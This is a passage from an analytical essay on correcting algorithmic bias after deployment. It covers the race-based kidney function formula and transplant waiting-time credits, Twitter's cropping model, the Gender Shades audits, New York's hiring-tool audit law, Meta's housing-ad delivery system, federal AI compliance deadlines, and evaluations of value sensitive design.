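Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. They can't easily measure this rate, so they estimate it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor depends largely on waiting time.

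From 1999 the standard formulas raised the estimate for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this to the claim that Black people have more muscle on average, which would raise their creatinine. In outline, one widely used version was

eGFR = *f*(creatinine, age, sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black.

If the first part of the formula gave 18, a white patient could start earning waiting time at once. For a Black patient, the formula multiplied 18 by 1.159, giving about 20.9, which was too high to qualify. That patient could start earning time only when the first part fell to about 17.3 or when they began dialysis. An older formula multiplied by 1.21, which lowered the qualifying point to about 16.5.

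The 2021 replacement is

eGFR = *g*(creatinine, age, sex).

The formula's developers refitted all of it without race instead of only deleting the race multiplier. As a result, estimates fell somewhat for Black patients and rose slightly for everyone else.

An ethics review in 1999 might have approved the multiplier, which complicates the case for early ethical design. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025) that many race adjustments began as well-intentioned efforts to serve Black patients better, and that nobody checked carefully enough how they worked in practice.

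The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for US transplant programmes, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban helped future candidates, but existing ones kept the waiting-time start dates the old formulas had given them. So in December 2022 the OPTN board voted unanimously to credit the lost time, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* announced. From 5 January 2023, every kidney programme had a year to tell its patients, search its records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula, and apply to have those candidates' start dates moved earlier.

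By July 2023, programmes had obtained 6,103 waiting-time modifications, according to OPTN (2023). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each, and 51,061 years in total, according to a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* summarised by HealthDay (2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so many of these candidates moved a long way up the list.

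When the credit began, transplants among Black candidates also rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (margin of error 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Because the decline was the same size in both groups, it probably has a common cause and doesn't suggest that the repair is wearing off, although ConsultantLive, a medical news site, presents it as a sign that the gains have stalled.

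Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, said in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) that other candidates may have avoided a loss only because more kidneys became available. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of registry data, also found more transplants for Black candidates, but no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in deaths on the waiting list. It covered only the first 14 months, when most people with restored time were still waiting.

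Missing records limited the repair. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the national list had flagged for review. Only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 had no blood test on file to show that they qualified, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. Results from other clinics and laboratories might have helped some of the 104, but the transplant centre could not see them. Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had regular care before their kidneys failed, and so may leave those who fell ill quickly or rarely saw a doctor worse off.

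An organisation that may later have to compensate people for a faulty decision needs to keep a record of each decision and the data behind it. These records are easy to set up at the start but may be impossible to recreate afterwards. If a firm deleted the scores from its CV tool, for instance, it could not find the applicants it had wrongly rejected.

### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photographs for its timeline. The model, trained on records of where people look in pictures, scored every part of an image, and the software centred the crop near the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted tall images containing two faces, most famously the faces of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell, and complained that the crop favoured the white face.

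Twitter replied that its analyses had so far found no racial or gender bias. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company also admitted that it should have anticipated the possible harm when it designed the feature. One of its tests had used only 200 pairs of pictures for each comparison. That gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

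Three Twitter employees then ran a larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined photographs of two celebrities, picked at random from different groups, and recorded which person the model chose. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to 1 percentage point. An unbiased model would choose each group 50 per cent of the time.

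| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

These preferences are modest, but the software turned them into all-or-nothing results. If one face scored even slightly higher than another, the software cropped the picture around that face every time anyone posted it.

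The cause was less clear. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the model favoured Black men over white men, and it favoured white women less than before. The researchers suspected that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds in many of the pictures, but they did not establish this. They also looked into complaints that the model cropped to women's bodies. It missed the head in no more than three of 100 pictures of either sex, usually because it cropped to something like the number on a sports shirt.

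Yee and colleagues considered keeping the model and choosing the crop partly at random, averaging several high-scoring points, or letting users pick among them. They recommended removing the model where possible, because equal cropping rates across groups would not have solved the whole problem. Cropping a Black person out of a picture of software engineers means something different from cropping the same person out of a picture of criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". By May 2021 Twitter was showing standard-shaped photographs in full to all users of its phone apps, with a preview for the person posting.

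Twitter's withdrawal of its image-cropping model counts as a repair of the product, but not of the model, which was never made fair. People could still share pictures, with more control than before. By contrast, when Google blocked the word "gorilla" in its Photos app, users lost a search term and got nothing in its place. A fair test of a withdrawal is whether the people who relied on the feature can still do what they used it for. Twitter passes that test, although its timeline became less uniform. A bank that withdrew a biased lending model would pass only if it had another way to decide on loans, and it would then have to test that for bias too.

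Withdrawal also has the practical advantage of not requiring a full diagnosis. Twitter could remove the disparity without finding out why it arose.

### Conditions that the repairs shared

In each case, someone could identify at least part of the cause, had the access to change it, and could measure the result. The cases differed more in how much authority that person had to order the change.

| | Health-risk algorithm | Kidney formula | Photo cropping |
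|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Cost as the target | The race multiplier | Picking one point from close scores; the rest uncertain |
| Access | Optum could retrain the model | Programmes could switch formulas | Twitter ran the feature |
| Authority | Optum; no known public order | OPTN, over all US transplant programmes | Twitter |
| Measure | Extra illness at the same score | Years restored and transplants | How often the model chose each group |

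The kidney repair has the strongest evidence of benefit to real people, and it is also the one that an outside body could compel. Transplant programmes had to certify to OPTN that they had finished their reviews. But OPTN's power is limited. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems elsewhere in medicine have adopted the new formula unevenly. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that even within transplant care, the share of candidates who got time back varied between centres.

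These conditions do not guarantee success, as the reversal of the British police's face-matching repair shows. The difference may be how much the operator had to give up. Police forces lost leads under the stricter threshold, whereas Twitter gave up a minor convenience and the kidney order caused other patients no measurable loss. With only three successes to go on, the operator's small loss explains the pattern about as well as the four conditions do. A stronger test would be a repair that lasted even though its operator gave up a lot.

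Someone also has to keep collecting the data needed to check a repair after it is made. The kidney formula no longer uses race, but a Reuters report by Lapid in March 2026 pointed out that monitoring the policy still depends on collecting data on race.

### What the repairs could not undo

The 51,061 restored years are a rare measurement of the harm that builds up while a fault stays in place. They understate that harm because they cover only people who were still on the list and could prove their case. Restoring patients' priority also could not undo the physical deterioration that worsens with time on dialysis. Some Black patients died or became too weak for surgery before the rules changed, and the credit did not help those who had already received a kidney after waiting too long.

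Even if hospitals adopted Optum's new target, it would change only later selections. It would not help a patient whose diabetes got worse in a year when the programme did not select them, and who could not have known that a score was the reason. Twitter's crops did much less harm to any one person, though the company could not take back pictures that people had already seen.

Good Morning America reported that Jazmin Evans, a kidney patient, learned in 2023 that her waiting time for a transplant should have begun in 2015 instead of 2019. The hospital had to write to her because she was still on the list. Evans told The Markup that other people affected will probably never find out.

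## Audits and legal orders for systems already in use

Transplant centres reviewed their old records because the OPTN ordered them to. Most organisations that run AI systems are not overseen by a body like this, so the pressure to repair their systems has to come from researchers who test the product, a law that requires audits, a lawsuit, or a government deadline.

### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, 46 per cent of whom had darker skin. Gizmodo reported that IBM's program and the Chinese program Face++ misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

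In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies their findings in a paper that didn't name any of them. They published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on photographs they had not shared with any company, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the worst-served and best-served of four groups (darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men).

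| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points at the three named companies. Overall error also fell by 6 to 8 points, so these repairs didn't make the systems fairer by making them less accurate, as many output corrections do. The companies' statements suggest that they mostly collected more varied training data, which changes the underlying model of a product already in use.

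This was not a randomised comparison. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked the first three companies partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its product to police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too. Nobody tested either product in 2017, so both may have been improving as fast as the first three companies' products. A stronger design would test twenty companies, publish the names of ten chosen at random, and then test all twenty again. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit probably at least hastened them.

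The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification. Researchers had publicly audited both companies on that task, and both had then released updates for it. The paper suggests that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that the audits cover. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

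IBM's response also created a new problem. To get more varied faces, it built a dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to have their faces used for this purpose.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers hiring tools like the CV-ranking program. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that employers who break the law face civil penalties.

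The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool shortlists 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post the 0.7 and keep using the tool. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit, so an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to post it.

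The city also left auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules specify what an audit must report, but not how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may leave certain periods out of the data, as long as it discloses this.

Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for posted audits from 391 employers and found only 18. Some of the other 373 may not have used a tool of this kind. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool counts, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

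In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of the law's enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

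Suppose an employer saw those figures and estimated its chance of being caught at 1 in 17. If the penalty were $10,000 and the yearly audit cost $5,000 (both invented amounts), ignoring the law would cost the employer about $590 on average, much less than the audit. The chance of being caught is even lower for a company that the department never examines.

The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain. It therefore regulates the outcome, unlike New York City's law, which regulates the paperwork. None of the evidence from New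 York shows whether any employer made its tool fairer.

### Meta's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram can aim a housing ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one race or sex, because Meta's software shows the ad to people it predicts will respond. In 2019 Meta settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and changed the tools that advertisers use to choose an audience. Researchers later found that those tools still produced skewed audiences. In 2022 Meta settled a case brought by the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how its software delivers ads, using what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

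The system compares two sets of figures. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings, or impressions, of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men and women each make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but men receive 40 per cent of the ad's impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Closing the gap would require moving one impression in ten from women to men. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

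To close such a gap, Meta changes the outcome of its auctions. Whenever it has space to show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete on

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score.

Suppose a flat-rental ad has a bid of 2, an estimated chance of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.05, so it loses to a shoe ad worth 0.055. If the system raises the bid by a quarter, the rental ad's value becomes 0.06 and it wins. A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer that doesn't explicitly include race or sex. The system doesn't change the predictions that caused the skew, and Meta's paper on it, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), classifies it as post-processing.

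The settlement requires that, of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7 per cent have a variance by sex below 10 per cent and 81 per cent have a variance by estimated race below 10 per cent. For a stricter limit of 5 per cent, the targets are 84.5 per cent of ads for sex and 61 per cent for estimated race.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, so the researchers used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

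The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. The variance by sex was already within 5 per cent for most of the ads without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This may make those ads look closer to the target than they were.

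The system also made ads more expensive. For the same budget, an ad reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. As a result, some people never saw an ad for a flat they might have rented. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less, including the group the system was supposed to help.

This loss was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. But they built their audiences from voter records that state each person's race, while Meta would have to rely on its estimates of race.

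The wording of the targets leaves other gaps. The targets count impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give every ad the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. If spending on housing ads is as uneven as it is on political ads, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while exempting the largest 19 per cent of ads, which would account for 79 per cent of all impressions. This case is hypothetical, but Imana and colleagues recommend that the settlement's official reviewer check for it.

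### Comply or switch off

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies 365 days to bring the "high-impact" AI they were already using up to a minimum standard. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its effects, have someone who did not develop it review the assessment, keep monitoring the system, train its operators, give people a way to appeal, and invite feedback. If a system still fell short on 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

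An agency can avoid the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact after all, or by running it as a pilot of limited scale and duration. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, but has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

When the deadline passed, journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

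| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use complied, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
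| Environmental Protection | Reclassified a records system; its remaining high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security | Published no update by the deadline |

The deadline had an effect, though an agency could often meet it by changing a label. The inventories record whether an agency says it has a safeguard, which isn't evidence that the system treats people better.

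The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its update in late July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguards. But its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards previously listed for it. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, removed the safeguard entries for a licence-plate reader and reclassified it as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025.

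ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the Hurricane Score, used since 2019 to rate how likely people with open immigration cases were to abscond. The other screened job applicants' CVs and had been in use only since January. ICE gave no reason, so it's unclear whether the deadline was the cause.

A month later, a CV screener might not have counted as high-impact. OMB's memorandum presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't, provided that an official independently reviews the evidence and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, otherwise welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence the decision and is now exempt from the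 safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

DHS's new AI directive, in effect since September, also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's minimum standard should still apply, but DHS's additional limits, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, are less secure.

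A rule of this kind also depends on a complete list of systems. Records that advocacy groups obtained in court show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. Even an accurate list may not reveal much. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found the required information in DHS's January inventory, but little about how well the enforcement tools worked. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the government's minimal transparency standards.

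The European Union's AI Act is more lenient towards existing systems. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025. The main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027. A system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. Companies that released general-purpose models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

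This exemption spares companies the expense of reworking every old product, but it could discourage major repairs. If the maker of an unfair CV-screening tool retrained it on a better target, the tool might come under the Act, while merely reordering its shortlists might leave it exempt. The duties for hiring tools haven't started, so nobody knows yet whether companies will respond this way.

### When an audit leads to repair

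Meta's ads allow a rare comparison between a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment. The settlement sets targets for housing ads but not for job and credit ads, to which Meta extended its system voluntarily. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under each label. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the people who saw the ad were Black. When it was labelled as a housing ad, the share was 43 to 44 per cent, close to the estimated 42 per cent of the eligible audience who were Black. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 per cent. Meta had the same technology in all three cases but used it fully only for housing ads, where a court could enforce a target. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but the difference was consistent.

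Gender Shades had no legal force but still got results, probably because it named three competitors. Customers could compare them, and none of the three wanted to come last. A New York employer that posts a poor impact ratio on its website faces no similar pressure, because nobody ranks employers by their ratios and job applicants seldom use them to choose where to apply. Publicity also works only while people are paying attention, as British police showed when they quietly dropped their fairer face-matching threshold.

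Independent access matters because owners' figures can make their systems look better than they are. IBM reported that its updated program misclassified 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99 per cent confidence. Meta's settlement provides for an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It can't inspect Meta's systems, runs no test ads and receives no cost data, so it could not have discovered that the ads were reaching fewer people.

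Audits have to be repeated, because a single audit misses later changes in the system's behaviour. Repeating one can be cheap when the product is open to ordinary customers. Imana and colleagues' 36 pairs of ads had a total budget of $1,440, and any advertiser could run them again. A rejected applicant can't test a CV tool that only employers can use, so for such tools the law would have to give an auditor access and require repeat audits.

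## Value sensitive design in practice: reviews, experiments and interviews

Value sensitive design is meant to prevent some of the faults that audits and legal orders uncover after a product is built. The obvious test is whether teams that use it build better technology, but most studies measure something easier, such as how closely teams followed the method or how many values they thought of.

### How completely projects apply the method

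For *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (2018), Winkler and Spiekermann searched four online libraries and the website of Friedman's research group for papers from 1996 to 2016. They excluded papers from related fields that applied none of the method's three investigations, which left 113.

| Main contribution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Working out what particular values mean | 63 |
| Developing a single technique | 22 |
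| Proposing an extension of the method | 11 |
| Developing a technology with all three investigations | 17 |

Only 15 per cent of the papers, then, could show how the whole method works on a real design. Those 17 projects included a travel aid for deaf-blind bus passengers, a phone system for parents to monitor teenagers, and the cookie controls for the Mozilla browser. Most of them left out or did not report some of the steps that are supposed to make the method work:

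| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical features that address the chosen values | 17 |
| A study of people that others could repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Possible conflicts between values | 7 |
| Returning to an earlier investigation | 4 |
| A repeatable way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured way of handling conflicts | 1 |

Seven of the projects went straight from desk work to the technical investigation and studied people only afterwards. If the makers of the CV tool worked in this order, they would start on ethics early but hear from applicants only after a design existed.

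These counts come from published academic papers, so they don't show how companies use the method, and they may miss steps that a team took but left out of a short conference paper. Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed how the projects were run, not whether the products turned out well. They call for more best practices "evaluated on their long-term effects", which suggests that such evaluations were scarce.

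In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) started with 474 studies published up to 2024 and kept the 37 that applied value sensitive design to AI without altering the method. Of these, 21 carried out all three of the method's investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical), but only one reported repeating a design phase. Some teams did refine prototypes after feedback, while others collected feedback and left the redesign for later.

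Autonomy and privacy were the most common values, appearing in 17 and 15 of the 37 studies respectively. None addressed universal usability, which is one of Friedman's 13 values and is what accessibility overlays are supposed to provide. For most values, researchers relied more on the literature or their own outlook than on what stakeholders told them. Only one study mentioned generative AI. Because Cociancig and Heuer excluded studies that changed the method, their review is a poor guide to versions adapted for AI, which may work better.

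The least transparent step was turning a value into a technical requirement. One of the reviewed studies conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible". For example, the makers of the CV tool could protect privacy by deleting every rejected CV after a month, or by encrypting the CVs and keeping them for years. The method does not specify which to choose. Stakeholders may not be able to help much either, because choosing between technical options often requires AI expertise they lack.

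In 2023, Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed nearly three decades of value sensitive design, concentrating on the technical investigation. Cociancig and Heuer cite this review as evidence that researchers often neglect that step, but did not find the same neglect in AI projects. The two findings could both be true if AI projects usually include a technical investigation but describe it badly. Some of the AI studies used terms such as "technical analyses" without explaining what the researchers did. Gerdes and Frandsen also question how the method can keep a system that continues to learn in line with human values that also change.

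### An experiment on finding values

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether moral philosophy helps people notice values that ordinary product planning misses. Each of the 71 participants, all master's students in information systems, worked on one of three products: an app that organises bike couriers, a smart teddy bear, or a start-up's system for consulting doctors online. The students assigned to the medical system mostly worked in pairs, so the experiment produced 54 sets of answers.

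The students first had about six hours of lectures on product planning and drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features a product will gain over time. They based it on technological trends, competitors and what customers might need. Some weeks later, after six hours of lectures on ethics, they examined the same product from three angles:

- **Utilitarianism:** whom the product might benefit or harm.
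- **Virtue ethics:** how it might affect people's character in the long run.
- **Deontology:** which of the students' own moral principles it might undermine or support.

The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student or team had it. The table gives the averages.

| | Product roadmap | Added by the ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
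| Groups of stakeholders | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The originality score is

1 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of value ideas a participant had and each *s* is the share of participants who had the same idea. A score of 0.30 therefore means that, on average, 70 per cent of participants had each idea, while a score of 0.60 means that 40 per cent did. The ethical analysis also covered about twice as many kinds of value. Utilitarianism produced the most new value ideas, 9.3 on average, followed by virtue ethics with 5.9 and deontology with 2.5.

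These differences are large, but the students always did the ethical analysis second, when they already knew the product, which may have favored it. Ignoring repeated ideas worked against it, since a student who had listed privacy in the roadmap got no credit for raising it again.

A bigger problem is that the utilitarian exercise told students to look for harms and the roadmap exercise did not. The difference between ten harms and none shows that a conventional roadmap gives people little reason to think about harm, but not that they need moral philosophy to do so. A third group, told only to list what could go wrong and for whom, might have found just as many. Spiekermann also helped develop value-based engineering, the method the three ethical exercises came from, so a replication by other researchers would be especially useful.

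Nobody built any of the products with the new ideas, so the experiment can't show whether the ideas were useful. A list of ten predicted harms could still miss the most serious one. Bednar and Spiekermann could check the predictions for the courier app, because they modelled it on Foodora, a delivery company that has since drawn criticism for low pay and harsh policies towards its riders. They could count how many students predicted those problems and how many predicted problems that never arose.

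The ethical analysis also had gaps. Technical ideas made up about 62 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps, but less than 5 per cent of those in the ethical analysis. That is roughly 180 technical ideas against 60, even though the ethical analysis produced more than four times as many value ideas overall. Students may have felt they had already dealt with matters such as security. Environmental values were almost absent from both tasks. Bednar and Spiekermann recommend adding the ethical questions to ordinary planning, which fits these results better than replacing one with the other.

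### The missing comparison with late repair

None of these studies compares a team that used value sensitive design with a matched team that built the same product and fixed it afterwards. They therefore can't show whether the method reduces harm more than fixing the product later, or whether it costs less.

Researchers could directly compare early value sensitive design with later repairs, at least on a small scale, by giving 40 teams the same brief and budget for a CV tool. Half the teams, chosen at random, would spend 60 hours on value sensitive design before building anything. The others would start building at once and spend 60 hours on repairs after outside testers had reported faults. Assessors who did not know which approach each team had used would then test every tool on new CVs. The researchers would also have to estimate the harm that the second group's tools would have done before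 the repairs, because otherwise the comparison would favour waiting.

Students could make up many of the teams in an experiment on value sensitive design. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for engineering courses. But it notes that students have few chances to survey real stakeholders or see a design in use, so a classroom experiment would test a weakened version of the method.

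### Are stakeholders' wishes moral values?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that designers who use value sensitive design risk inferring what they ought to do from what people want, an inference philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Suppose a firm surveys recruiters and applicants and finds that recruiters like to see photographs beside applicants' names and that most applicants don't mind. The firm has learned what people prefer, but it hasn't shown that using photographs is fair.

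Friedman and her colleague David Hendry reply that they deliberately left the choice of moral theory open because moral philosophers disagree widely. Designers can supply a theory that suits their work. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, based a version of the method for healthcare robots on care ethics, which centres on relationships and people's needs. The method also gives designers some moral guidance through its list of 13 values, including human welfare and freedom from bias.

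Designers can add moral reasoning to value sensitive design, but few do so explicitly. Only two of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed derived their values from a stated ethical theory. Bednar and Spiekermann propose making several ethical theories a standard part of the process. That would give teams more moral considerations to weigh, but a designer's principle can be as mistaken as a stakeholder's wish. The theories can also disagree, and the team would still have to choose between them.

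Surveys and interviews are still useful despite Manders-Huits's objection, because a firm can't judge whether photographs are fair without knowing how recruiters use them and how that affects applicants. The objection applies when designers treat the survey result as the answer to whether the photographs are fair.

### Settling conflicts between values

Value sensitive design is better at revealing conflicts than at settling them. In one of Friedman's studies, which Gammon and colleagues use as a teaching example, office workers without a view got large screens showing live video of a nearby public plaza. The screens could make the office more pleasant, but people in the plaza could not see who was watching them. A stakeholder analysis identifies both groups, but it doesn't determine how much loss of privacy is acceptable for the sake of a better office.

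Sometimes a different design removes most of the conflict. Blurring the people in the video, for instance, would keep much of the view. When no such design exists, teams can use value dams and flows, which discards options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. This was the only structured way of handling conflicts that Winkler and Spiekermann found in the 17 projects. One team working on military AI used a newer alternative, participatory value evaluation, to rank people's preferences.

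Counting objections can still overlook a small group. Suppose the makers of the CV tool survey 200 applicants about adding a timed test, and all six disabled applicants strongly object. They make up 3 per cent of the sample, below the 7 to 10 per cent that projects have used as a threshold, so the team would keep the test. The team could instead apply the threshold to each group separately, which would rule the test out. But somebody has to decide which groups to count separately, and that moral judgement can't be derived from the technique.

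### What happens after launch

Another complaint is that the method concentrates on the period before launch. Friedman advises preparing for values that emerge later, but the three investigations include no separate step for doing so. Mark de Reuver and colleagues, whose 2020 article Pozzi and Tacq discuss, proposed adding one. In this fourth step, called reflexivity, the provider of a digital platform regularly checks whether the platform still serves its intended values and whether it has raised new problems. If the intended values change as a result, the other three investigations begin again.

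This is a good answer to the complaint, and it makes later repair an official part of value sensitive design. A firm could follow the method and still retrofit its product every year. The choice would then be how to divide money and effort between the first design and later reviews.

Pozzi and Tacq object that making providers responsible for the extra step is little practical help when providers neglect it. In their example of software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, a doctor may trust a wrong score over the patient's account, and the patient has no power to order a review of the software. Pozzi and Tacq therefore want methods that patient activists and other outsiders can use.

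### When companies raise ethical questions

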